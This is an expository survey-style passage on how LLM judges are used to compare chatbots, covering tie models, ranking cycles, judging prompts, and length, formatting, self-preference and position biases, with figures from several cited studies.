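One tie parameter may not be enough. Fitted to the three-model example above, Davidson's formula puts A ahead of B by 0.51 and B ahead of C by 0.88. It predicts about 12 ties between A and B, 12 between B and C, and 10 between A and C, but the actual counts were 24, 0 and 10. The total is right, but a formula with one tie parameter can't fit frequent ties between A and B when B and C never tie.

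Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in real data in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. They fitted 30 statistical models to 1,374,996 votes on 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. To address the problem, they gave each chatbot up to 20 extra parameters, called factors, which combine to set a separate tie parameter for each pair. They measured the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair, giving more weight to pairs with many votes.

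| Tie parameters | Rao–Kupper, fitted data | Rao–Kupper, held-out data | Davidson, fitted data | Davidson, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 10 factors | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 factors | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

With 20 factors, the error on the fitted data fell about sixfold, less than the "two orders of magnitude" claimed in the paper. On the held-out tenth of the data, 10 factors halved the error, but 20 did no better than a single parameter. The 20-factor version has 2,709 parameters for 3,455 pairs of chatbots, so it was probably fitting noise.

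Statistical models that predicted ties better ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from all 30 statistical models and found Kendall correlations between 0.96 and 1. Even at 0.96, two rankings put 98% of pairs in the same order. The top chatbots' positions were stable, and most of the changes were lower down. Allowing for correlations between chatbots' performances affected the order more than the treatment of ties did. Half credit for ties is therefore enough to produce a ranking from this much data, but predicting how often two chatbots will tie requires a more detailed model.

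### What a tie means

Half credit treats a tie as evidence that two models are close in quality. Elo ratings do the same, because a draw lowers the higher-rated model's rating and raises the other's. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that many draws instead happen because the prompt is so easy, or has such a definite answer, that both models get it right.

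Their main test used 106,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 24,000 from its sister site for search and 30,000 from the one for images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Going through the votes in order, they predicted each result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates improved the predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though they still had to predict draws. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill, a system designed for matching video-game players, to 3.0% for Elo. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help, so the benefit didn't come simply from using less data.

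Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Most other difficulty and subjectivity ratings made no significant difference. The gap between the two models' own ratings had little effect, and the 10% of battles with the widest gaps had only 4–11% fewer draws.

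This is good evidence that the prompt affects the tie rate, but weaker evidence against the tie formulas. Davidson's formula also predicts that the rating gap has a small effect on the tie rate. If equal models tie 35% of the time, it predicts a tie rate of 34% when one model is twice as strong as the other and 30% when it is four times as strong. The gains in prediction were small, and they came from ratings that are updated after every vote, so they may not carry over to scores fitted to all the votes at once.

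Ties may be worth counting in a ranking even if easy prompts cause many of them, because someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions may want to know that two candidates usually do equally well. Those ties are little help in judging which model is better at hard questions, and harder prompts would be a better test of that.

The judge may also be unable to tell the responses apart, as Rao and Kupper assumed. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) had 12 language models judge pairs of arguments that people had already compared. The human judges chose a tie less often than they chose either argument. Mistral-7B, a small open model, declared ties in up to 92% of cases when it had to reason step by step before answering, while larger models declared fewer. Adding worked examples to the prompt reversed the small models' tendency to declare ties, but made them favour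 one of the two arguments more strongly. Because the tie rate depends so heavily on the judge and the wording of its prompt, it is weak evidence about the arguments themselves.

Several judges can help separate these explanations. If they all declare ties on the same prompts, the prompts are probably easy or the responses very similar. If one judge declares ties far more often than the others on the same pairs, that judge is probably less able to detect differences or needs a larger difference to pick a winner.

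### When one score per model is not enough

All these methods place the models on a single line, but the pairwise results may not fit on one. Suppose a judge ranks three models on three prompts:

| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on two prompts out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Each has three wins and three losses, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three equal scores and predicts that each pair will split evenly, but every pair splits 67% to 33%. The judge was consistent on each prompt, and the cycle appears only when the prompts are combined.

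A judge can also contradict itself on a single prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured how often this happened in four sets of three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions produced contradictory preferences, and the rate was highest when all three models were similar in quality. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. That is barely better than chance, since a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, 25% of the time. Position bias caused some of the contradictions, and letting the judge declare ties made them more common.

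GPT-4 Turbo's win rates for 20 models contained no cycles once they were averaged over many instructions and both orders of the responses. But the sizes of the win rates didn't always fit a single score per model. GPT-4 Turbo's own responses tied with GPT-4o's overall, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. With single scores, GPT-4 Turbo's should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. They won 72%, a difference that may be sampling error. When the models were ranked by their win rates against each of the 20 in turn, only 20% of them kept the same position in every ranking.

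Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, tested whether cycles of contradictory verdicts are a sign of an unreliable ranking. Two judges, GPT-5 and the open model M-Prometheus-14B, compared 20 models on 80 questions and four paraphrases of each. Versions of a question that produced more cycles tended to give rankings further from Chatbot Arena's. Huang and colleagues then kept only the half of the versions with the fewest cycles in each subject. On a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (reversed rankings), the average distance from Chatbot Arena's ranking fell from 0.068 to 0.056 for GPT-5 and from 0.083 to 0.070 for M-Prometheus. Filtering helped in five of the eight subjects for each judge.

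The count of contradictions includes cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Under Rao and Kupper's assumption, these verdicts can all be correct, because A may be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with each gap too small to notice but the combined gap large enough. Filtering out such cases could therefore remove accurate verdicts. Filtering also can't correct a consistent bias, since a judge that always prefers the longer response will rarely produce a cycle.

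Huang and colleagues also checked whether Bradley–Terry scores could predict comparisons that they had left out of the fit. Even without filtering, the scores did slightly better on average than a separate win rate for each pair. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because a separate win rate rests on fewer comparisons and so is noisier. Their other checks were less favourable, and for GPT-5 without filtering they judged the Bradley–Terry model a likely poor fit in two of the eight subjects.

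## What the judge model is asked and how it answers

The wording of a judging prompt partly determines how many ties appear in the results. It also specifies which qualities the judge model should reward, although judges often reward others too, such as length and formatting.

### The parts of a judging prompt

Zheng and colleagues published a default prompt that later researchers adapted. The judge must choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt ends with slots for the question and the two responses, which are labelled as the answers of Assistant A and Assistant B. These labels can affect the judge's choice, since one early judge, Claude-v1, favoured the name "Assistant A".

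The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names, but these may still influence its choice. The instruction about length is also hard to reconcile with the criterion, because a response with more depth and detail is usually longer.

The judge has to compare the responses in a short explanation before giving a verdict. Because a language model writes one token at a time, only an explanation written before the verdict can influence it. But the explanation and the verdict may both be wrong. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. One assistant gives the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 listed the three amounts correctly, added them up to $295 and declared the second assistant right. When given only the question, it gave the correct total of $280.

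Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies on ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before judging, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate request and then judged with that solution as a reference.

For general preferences, explanations help less. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human labels on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. When judges assessed five criteria in one request, asking for explanations slightly improved their average agreement with the human labels. Most of the gain came from three weak judges that also became better at giving a readable verdict, and six of the other nine did worse. When each criterion had its own request, explanations slightly reduced average agreement.

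A convincing explanation is also poor evidence that a verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people some of the judges' explanations without the responses and asked which verdict each one supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, readers chose the judge's verdict for 87% of the explanations and the human label for 2%.

The last part of the prompt specifies the answer's format, such as a single letter in double square brackets, so that a script can find the verdict. Judge models don't always follow this format. In Mikhailov and colleagues' main test, only 77% of outputs matched it exactly, though a less strict script recovered 90% of the verdicts. Researchers need a rule for the rest, because counting unreadable answers as ties would raise the tie rate for reasons unrelated to the responses being compared.

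### Three answer formats and the tie column

| Format | Judge's answer | When one reading gives a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | Never |
| Choice with a tie option | A, B or tie | When the judge declares one |
| Two scores | A number for each response | When the numbers are equal |

The pasta comparison used a forced choice. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used the same format for both summaries and dialogue. Because the judge must pick a winner in each pair, the tie column is empty even if many of the responses are equally good. A small preference for one position or for longer responses may be enough to decide those pairs.

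A tie option lets the judge avoid an arbitrary choice, but the judge decides how close is close enough. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, offered GPT-4 a tie and also counted a tie whenever swapping the responses changed its verdict. They then asked three people to judge only the pairs without a clear GPT-4 winner, and took the majority vote. For Reddit summaries, the results for their model against its SFT model were:

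| Who settled the unclear pairs | Win | Tie | Loss | Half-credit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | 36% | 3% | 79% | +58 |
| Three people | 61% | 7% | 32% | 64.5% | +29 |

On balance, people gave none of the unclear pairs to the new model and most of them to the SFT model. They counted many of GPT-4's ties as losses, which halved the new model's net win rate. This was an extreme case, since the unclear summaries split fairly evenly against a DPO model. Some other rows in the same table don't add up to 100%, so the exact figures may contain errors.

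With two scores, the tie rate depends on how much of the scale the judge uses. The researchers behind *Safe RLHF* asked GPT-4 to score each response out of ten, with good responses scoring above 5. Suppose a judge gives 60% of responses a 9, 20% an 8 and 20% a 10. If the two scores in a pair were independent, they would be equal with probability

$$0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.44.$$

A judge that spread its scores evenly from 1 to 10 would produce ties only 10% of the time. Real scores for the same prompt aren't independent, but a 44% tie rate, like that in the HC-RLHF row, could come largely from a judge that gives most responses a 9. Turning scores into verdicts also discards the margin, so 9 against 8 counts the same as 9 against 2.

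The tie rate also depends on the criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators declared a tie on 94.6% of pairs for safety, 72.4% for truthfulness and 13.8% for overall quality. Most requests were ordinary, so both responses were usually safe. Red-teaming prompts would probably produce fewer ties on safety.

The judges declared far fewer ties than the annotators. On safety in Yoruba, three of the judges matched the human label only 6% of the time because they almost always picked a winner. So even when a judge can declare a tie, it may not do so when people would.

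### Why one criterion cannot serve every task

Summaries, helpful answers and safe answers need different prompts because a quality that is good in one can be bad in another. Shen and colleagues told GPT-4 that a good summary is "both precise and concise" and leaves out unimportant details. Zheng and colleagues' default criterion, which emphasizes depth and detail, would lead the judge to prefer longer summaries. Small changes in wording also matter. Rafailov and colleagues found that asking for concision brought GPT-4's win rates on summaries closer to those from human judges.

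For helpfulness, Shen and colleagues asked which assistant followed the user's instructions better and gave the more tailored response. Extra detail counted only if it stayed on the question. They also covered some cases specific to dialogue. For example, if the user is ending the conversation, a good response lets it end.

On a harmful request, helpfulness and harmlessness can favour opposite responses. *Safe RLHF* gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The response that refuses and mentions the legal risks is more harmless, but the other is more helpful because it answers more fully and is better structured. A judge asked only for the "better" response has to choose which quality matters more, and the table won't show which it chose. Wu and colleagues asked which response was "more helpful". That is reasonable for ordinary requests, but if their test set included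 red-teaming prompts, as the full dataset does, the question could reward a model for complying with them.

Using a separate prompt for each criterion doesn't always keep the criteria fully apart. Shen and colleagues' harmlessness prompt still begins with an instruction to GPT-4 to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions better", which is the wrong test for a dangerous request. It then describes a harmless response and adds that two unsafe responses should tie. A tie may therefore mean that both models failed, and counting it as half a win would reward both for unsafe responses.

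The harmlessness prompt in *Safe RLHF* lists 14 kinds of harm, from animal abuse to incitement to violence. It also says that a response that avoids them all should try to add helpful information. When both responses are safe, the judge can therefore choose between them on helpfulness, which gives fewer ties than judging safety alone would.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer padded responses. They took 23 responses containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new version in front of the old one, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded response. GPT-4 failed 8.7% of the time (2 of 23), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed 91.3% of the time (21 of 23).

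The padding was obvious. In Zheng and colleagues' printed example about how cells make proteins, the added items are labelled "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased". GPT-3.5 still called the padded response more detailed, and Claude-v1 called it more in-depth. GPT-4 could usually spot obvious repetition, but the test does not show how it treated responses that were longer because they contained more information.

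Longer responses are sometimes better, so choosing them more than half the time isn't necessarily a bias. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared judges with people on the same pairs. People chose the longer response 60.2% of the time, and the judges chose it 64.9% of the time. On overall quality, the gap between judges and people was close to zero when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. It grew to 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses also differ in content, so length itself may not explain the whole gap.

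Norman and colleagues found less length bias. For each of their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that length bias had become much smaller since 2023, but warned that they had used a single prompt and a single measure, and had turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning.

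The correlations are suspiciously small. A judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 by chance over the benchmark's 2,391 comparisons, yet 17 of the 21 values are below 0.005. A judge that often agrees with people should share some of their preference for longer responses. The calculation may have cancelled out a real effect, for instance when it combined the two orders. Mikhailov and colleagues' direct comparison with people is better evidence, although it covers mostly older judges.

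Some researchers instead use a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both responses were equally long. AlpacaEval calculates it by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one of the predictors, and then setting that difference to zero.

Adjusting for length can change how large an improvement looks. On AlpacaEval, Wu and colleagues' method raised the ordinary win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 37.4% with standard DPO to 38.2%, a gain of 0.8 points. The length-controlled win rate rose from 40.4% to 43.4%, a gain of 2.9 points before rounding. With 805 prompts, either gain could be due to chance. Length control may also remove credit for useful detail along with credit for padding.

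### Formatting and style

Formatting can sway a judge even when the words stay the same. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected responses with a particular feature, such as bold text, and removed that feature to make a second version. They made 200 such pairs for each feature. A judge that ignored formatting would give the original version a half-credit score of about 50%. GPT-4 Turbo gave much higher scores:

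| Feature | Half-credit score for the version with it |
|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% |
| Links | 87.3% |
| Emojis | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% |

These scores measure how formatting affects which response wins when the content is the same. They don't measure how often formatting outweighs a real difference in quality, though Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the response with worse content.

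People like some of the same features. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred responses contained bold text, against 4.5% of the others. In AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 generally favours such formatting more than people do, and that it also favours emojis and links, which people don't particularly like. But the two datasets contain different prompts and responses, and the researchers didn't show people the edited pairs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

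This bias matters for comparisons of SFT, PPO and DPO models because preference training can teach a model to use more formatting. Zhang and colleagues added pairs favouring lists to a reward model's training data, equal to 0.7% of the original data. The reward model's score for lists in the same kind of test rose from 51% to 77.5%. A language model trained on such rewards could beat the SFT model it started from partly by writing more lists.

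### A judge's own family

A judge may also favour responses from itself or from related models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether the higher win rates came from self-preference.

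Mikhailov and colleagues used a better test, comparing each judge's verdicts on related models with those of both people and other judges. This helps to separate favouritism from a correct view that the related model is good. Nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed self-preference of 5 to 11 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for responses from a 2023 version of GPT-4.

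A judge's model family alone doesn't predict its bias. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but marked down the same GPT-4 version by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The bias was strongest for overall quality and naturalness and weakest for safety, so vague criteria may allow more bias.

Self-preference should matter less when an outside judge compares SFT, PPO and DPO versions of one small open model, since all three come from the same family. It matters more when one of the two responses is the judge's own. AlpacaEval used GPT-4 as both judge and opponent, so any preference for its own responses would lower every other model's win rate.

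### Why balancing the order leaves these biases in place

Showing each response first half the time cancels a simple position bias because the advantage of going first changes sides. Length, formatting and authorship stay with the response. Suppose a model would win a share $q$ of comparisons with an unbiased judge. Let $b$ be the advantage of appearing first and $d$ the advantage its responses get from being longer. Ignoring ties, its win rates are

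$$\text{first: } q + d + b, \qquad \text{second: } q + d - b, \qquad \text{average: } q + d.$$

If $q$ is 50%, $d$ is 9 points and $b$ is 15 points, the model wins 74% of comparisons when it goes first and 44% when it goes second. The average is 59%, even though the two models are equally good.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found large effects of this kind on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that already judges every pair in both orders. They rewrote one model's responses in several ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge each version against the same opponent.

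| Change to the responses | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Shortening the responses lowered the model's score almost five times as much as adding a factual error to each one. The rewriting model was instructed to keep every factual claim, though extreme compression may still have made the responses harder to read. Feuer and colleagues had listed correctness and conciseness among the judging criteria, so naming a quality in the prompt didn't ensure that the judge gave it much weight.

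In a separate test, Feuer and colleagues had four judges rate each model on five criteria and give an overall preference. Across models, the style ratings correlated almost perfectly with the overall results (0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style determined the overall results, because a high overall preference may also raise the style rating. The rewritten responses are stronger evidence, since Feuer and colleagues chose what to change. Researchers can check their own judge the same way by editing one feature of a model's responses and measuring how much the win rate changes.

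## Position bias: how it is measured and how large it is

Position bias is easier to isolate than a preference for length or formatting, because a researcher can swap the order of two responses without changing their text. If the verdict changes, the cause must be the order or chance. Researchers summarise these tests with two measures, and a judge that looks unbiased on one may score badly on the other.

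### Flip rate and first-position preference

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes after a swap. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, called it the conflict rate and defined it as

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[v_i^{12} \neq v_i^{21}\big].$$

Here $v_i^{12}$ is the verdict on pair $i$ when response 1 comes first, and $v_i^{21}$ is the verdict when response 2 comes first. The term in the sum is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. Verdicts refer to responses, not positions, so a judge that picks the first response shown both times has given different verdicts. A change from a win to a tie also counts as a difference.

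First-position preference measures how much more often the judge picks the first position than the second. Suppose the judge has to pick a winner. Let $f$ be the share of pairs on which it picks the first position in both orders, and $s$ the share on which it picks the second position in both orders. On all the other pairs it picks the same response twice, which gives each position one vote. Therefore

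$$\text{flip rate} = f + s, \qquad \text{first-position preference} = f - s.$$

The difference $f - s$ is also the gap between a model's win rate when its responses come first and its win rate when they come second. Flips toward either position count in the flip rate, but flips in opposite directions cancel in the first-position preference. If a judge picks the first position in both orders on 15% of pairs and the second position in both orders on another 15%, its flip rate is 30% and its first-position preference is zero.

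Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge with three worked examples in its prompt. It favoured the first position on 10.0% of pairs and the second on 12.5%. These nearly cancelled, so its net first-position preference was only −2.5 points, but its verdict depended on the order of the answers for 22.5% of pairs.

Papers also report first-position preference on different scales. Some give the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first position. Without ties, this is half of $f - s$. For example, a judge with $f$ = 20% and $s$ = 0 chooses the first position in 60% of its verdicts. A paper using this scale would report a bias of 0.10, although swapping the order changes a model's win rate by 20 points.

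### Vicuna against ChatGPT and Alpaca

Wang and colleagues tested the Vicuna Team's method with the same 80 questions and prompt. The prompt included instructions to give the scores before the explanation and not to let the order of the responses affect the judgment. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT and with Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Flip rate |
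|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% (37 of 80) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% (4 of 80) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% (66 of 80) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% (42 of 80) |

With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 41 questions when its answers came first and on 19 when they came second. A researcher who tested only with Vicuna first would have reported that it won more than half of the comparisons. The verdict changed with the order on 37 questions, more than the 22-question gap in wins. The other 15 changes did not affect the gap because they either cancelled one another or were only between a tie and a loss.

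GPT-4 gave Vicuna 74 wins over Alpaca in each order, but four of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped. These changes cancelled out, so they don't show up in the win rates.

ChatGPT was a far less stable judge, and it favoured the answer in the second position. On the same pairs of answers, it gave Vicuna two wins over ChatGPT when Vicuna's answer came first and 66 when it came second. Even when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca, more than half of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped.

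Wang and colleagues also grouped the questions by the difference between the two scores. GPT-4's verdicts often changed when the scores were within a point, and were fairly stable when the gap was three points or more. An order effect that adds a small bonus to one score would produce this pattern, because it could reverse a one-point lead but not a three-point lead.

### Nearly identical answers

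To make the test as hard as possible, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice at a temperature of 0.7, which gave pairs so similar that even people sometimes couldn't tell which answer was better. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 then judged each pair in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs. It favoured the first position on 24 pairs (30.0%) and the second on 4 (5.0%), a split that chance alone would rarely produce.

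The researchers repeated the test with three other prompts. One renamed the assistants, one asked for two scores instead of a choice, and one left out the request for an explanation and the warning about position bias. Each cell below gives the percentages of pairs on which the judge was consistent, favoured the first position, or favoured the second, in that order. Unreadable answers make up any remainder.

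| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 65.0 / 30.0 / 5.0 | 46.2 / 50.0 / 1.2 | 23.8 / 75.0 / 0.0 |
| Different names | 66.2 / 28.7 / 5.0 | 51.2 / 38.8 / 6.2 | 56.2 / 11.2 / 28.7 |
| Two scores | 51.2 / 46.2 / 2.5 | 55.0 / 33.8 / 11.2 | 20.0 / 80.0 / 0.0 |
| Shortened | 62.5 / 35.0 / 2.5 | 38.8 / 57.5 / 3.8 | 22.5 / 75.0 / 2.5 |

Much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias was a bias toward the label "Assistant A". When the assistants were renamed, it favoured the first position on only 11.2% of pairs and the second on 28.7%. Renaming made almost no difference to GPT-4's results, so its bias was due to position.

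Asking for two scores increased GPT-4's preference for the first position but reduced GPT-3.5's. The warning about position bias had little effect on GPT-4's consistency. With both the warning and the explanation removed, GPT-4 was consistent on only two fewer pairs out of 80.

When the two answers were identical, the judges always declared a tie. Position bias therefore seems to need at least a small difference between the answers, which the judge can treat as a reason to prefer one.

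The subject of the question mattered too.

| Subject | Consistent | Favoured first | Favoured second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Extracting information | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Role-play | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Science and engineering | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Humanities | 36% | 60% | 4% |

Consistency was highest on mathematics and coding, where an answer is often right or wrong, and lowest on open-ended questions, where a judge can find something to praise in either answer. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests about 50 comparisons per subject, so differences of a few points mean little. A consistent verdict can still be wrong, as GPT-4's were on some mathematics questions.

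Most comparisons involve responses that differ more than two samples from the same model do. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge GPT-3.5 against three other models, and its consistency rose with the difference in quality. Consistency was 67.5% against Claude-v1, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 98.8% (79 of 80 verdicts) against LLaMA-13B, which was not trained to follow instructions.

### Why close pairs flip more often

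A judge doesn't need to be more biased on close pairs for its verdicts to flip more often. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use a simple model of the order effect that explains why. Let $p_{\text{first}}$ be the probability that a response wins when it comes first, and $p_{\text{second}}$ the probability that it wins when it comes second. Leaving out ties,

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{first}}}{1-p_{\text{first}}} = g + b, \qquad \log\frac{p_{\text{second}}}{1-p_{\text{second}}} = g - b.$$

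The quality gap $g$ is how much better the judge rates the response than the other one in the pair, and $b$ is the advantage of coming first. Both are in log-odds, so $g = 0$ means an unbiased judge would choose each response half the time. A negative $b$ means the judge favours the second position.

| Quality gap $g$ | Win rate with no bias | First, with $b = 0.5$ | Second, with $b = 0.5$ | Difference |
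|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 66.8% | 42.6% | 24 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 5 points |

The bias is equally strong in both rows, but it shifts the win rate five times as much when the responses are close. It also changes the apparent winner in the first row, because the better response loses most of its comparisons when it comes second. SFT, PPO and DPO models often start from the same model and give similar responses, so position can have a large effect on their win rates.

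Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the formula. Counting ties as non-wins, Vicuna's two win rates against ChatGPT give $g = -0.56$ and $b = 0.61$ for GPT-4. With the same $b$, the formula predicts that Vicuna's win rate against Alpaca would be about 96% when first and 87% when second, a difference of seven questions, but the actual difference was zero. The formula correctly predicts a smaller difference than against ChatGPT but overestimates its size, probably because the calculation assumes the same quality gap on all 80 questions. If Vicuna was far ahead on most questions and clearly behind on a few, hardly any would have been close enough for the order to change the verdict.

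Judging each pair in both orders lets a researcher separate $g$ from $b$. The average of the two log-odds is $g$, and half their difference is $b$. With only one order, a researcher can estimate only the sum $g + b$, and can't tell whether a response was preferred for its quality or its position. Two verdicts on one pair don't reveal the log-odds, so $b$ has to be estimated from many swapped pairs.

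### Flips that happen by chance

The formula also shows why a high flip rate doesn't prove position bias. If the judge's two verdicts are independent random draws, with $g = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the verdict would change on 52% of pairs (38% favouring the first position and 14% the second). With no position bias, it would still change on about 50%, but those changes would favour each position equally often.

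At the other extreme, a judge that always gives the same verdict for the same order could have a flip rate of only 24%, with every flip favouring the first position. The flip rate therefore depends on both the judge's randomness and its bias.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 comparisons 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same comparison. This "flip rate", as Yagubyan calls it, measures changes between repeated trials, not the effect of swapping the answers. Yagubyan describes the order of the answers as random from trial to trial, so position may account for some of these changes. At a temperature of zero, the judges were more consistent, but some verdicts still changed.

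### The 2026 audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in March and April 2026. They used 21 judges from nine providers, ranging from small open models to the strongest models then available. Each judge compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' paper, in both orders and at a temperature of zero. For 17 of the judges, they also ran every comparison three to five times to measure flip rates. The study also included JudgeBench, a harder benchmark in which one response is objectively better.

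The reported position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favor the response in the first position. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

| Judge | Reported position bias | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
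| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

A newer or larger judge isn't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a reported bias of 0.083, compared with 0.013 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and 0.045 for GPT-4o, which is two years older. In Google's Gemini 2.5 family, the larger model was much less biased, with 0.002 for Pro and 0.125 for Flash.

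Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built for step-by-step reasoning would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This was a poor test of reasoning, because the researchers had switched reasoning off in the other two models and limited it in Gemini.

The bias figures need some caution because ties probably entered the calculation. If every verdict named a winner, the reported bias couldn't exceed half the flip rate, but it does for nine of the 17 judges, and for Qwen 3 8B it is slightly larger than the whole flip rate. A judge that declares a tie 20% of the time and splits its other verdicts evenly picks the first response 40% of the time, which would give it a "bias" of 0.10 without any preference for a position.

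The figure of 0.083 for GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't measure how far order would move a model's win rate. Its flip rate implies that a model's win rate on these pairs could differ by at most 11.4 points between the two orders. The audit also doesn't report which position each judge favoured.

Some judges gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs but still showed position bias. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would score 1.

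The repeated runs also help separate bias from chance. About 2.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's individual verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same item. With three runs per item, this means any two runs would disagree about 4% of the time, roughly as often as its verdict changed after the responses were swapped, so chance could explain nearly all of its flips. Two runs of Qwen 3 8B would disagree at most 1% of the time, but swapping the responses changed 18.9% of its verdicts, so almost all of its flips came from position.

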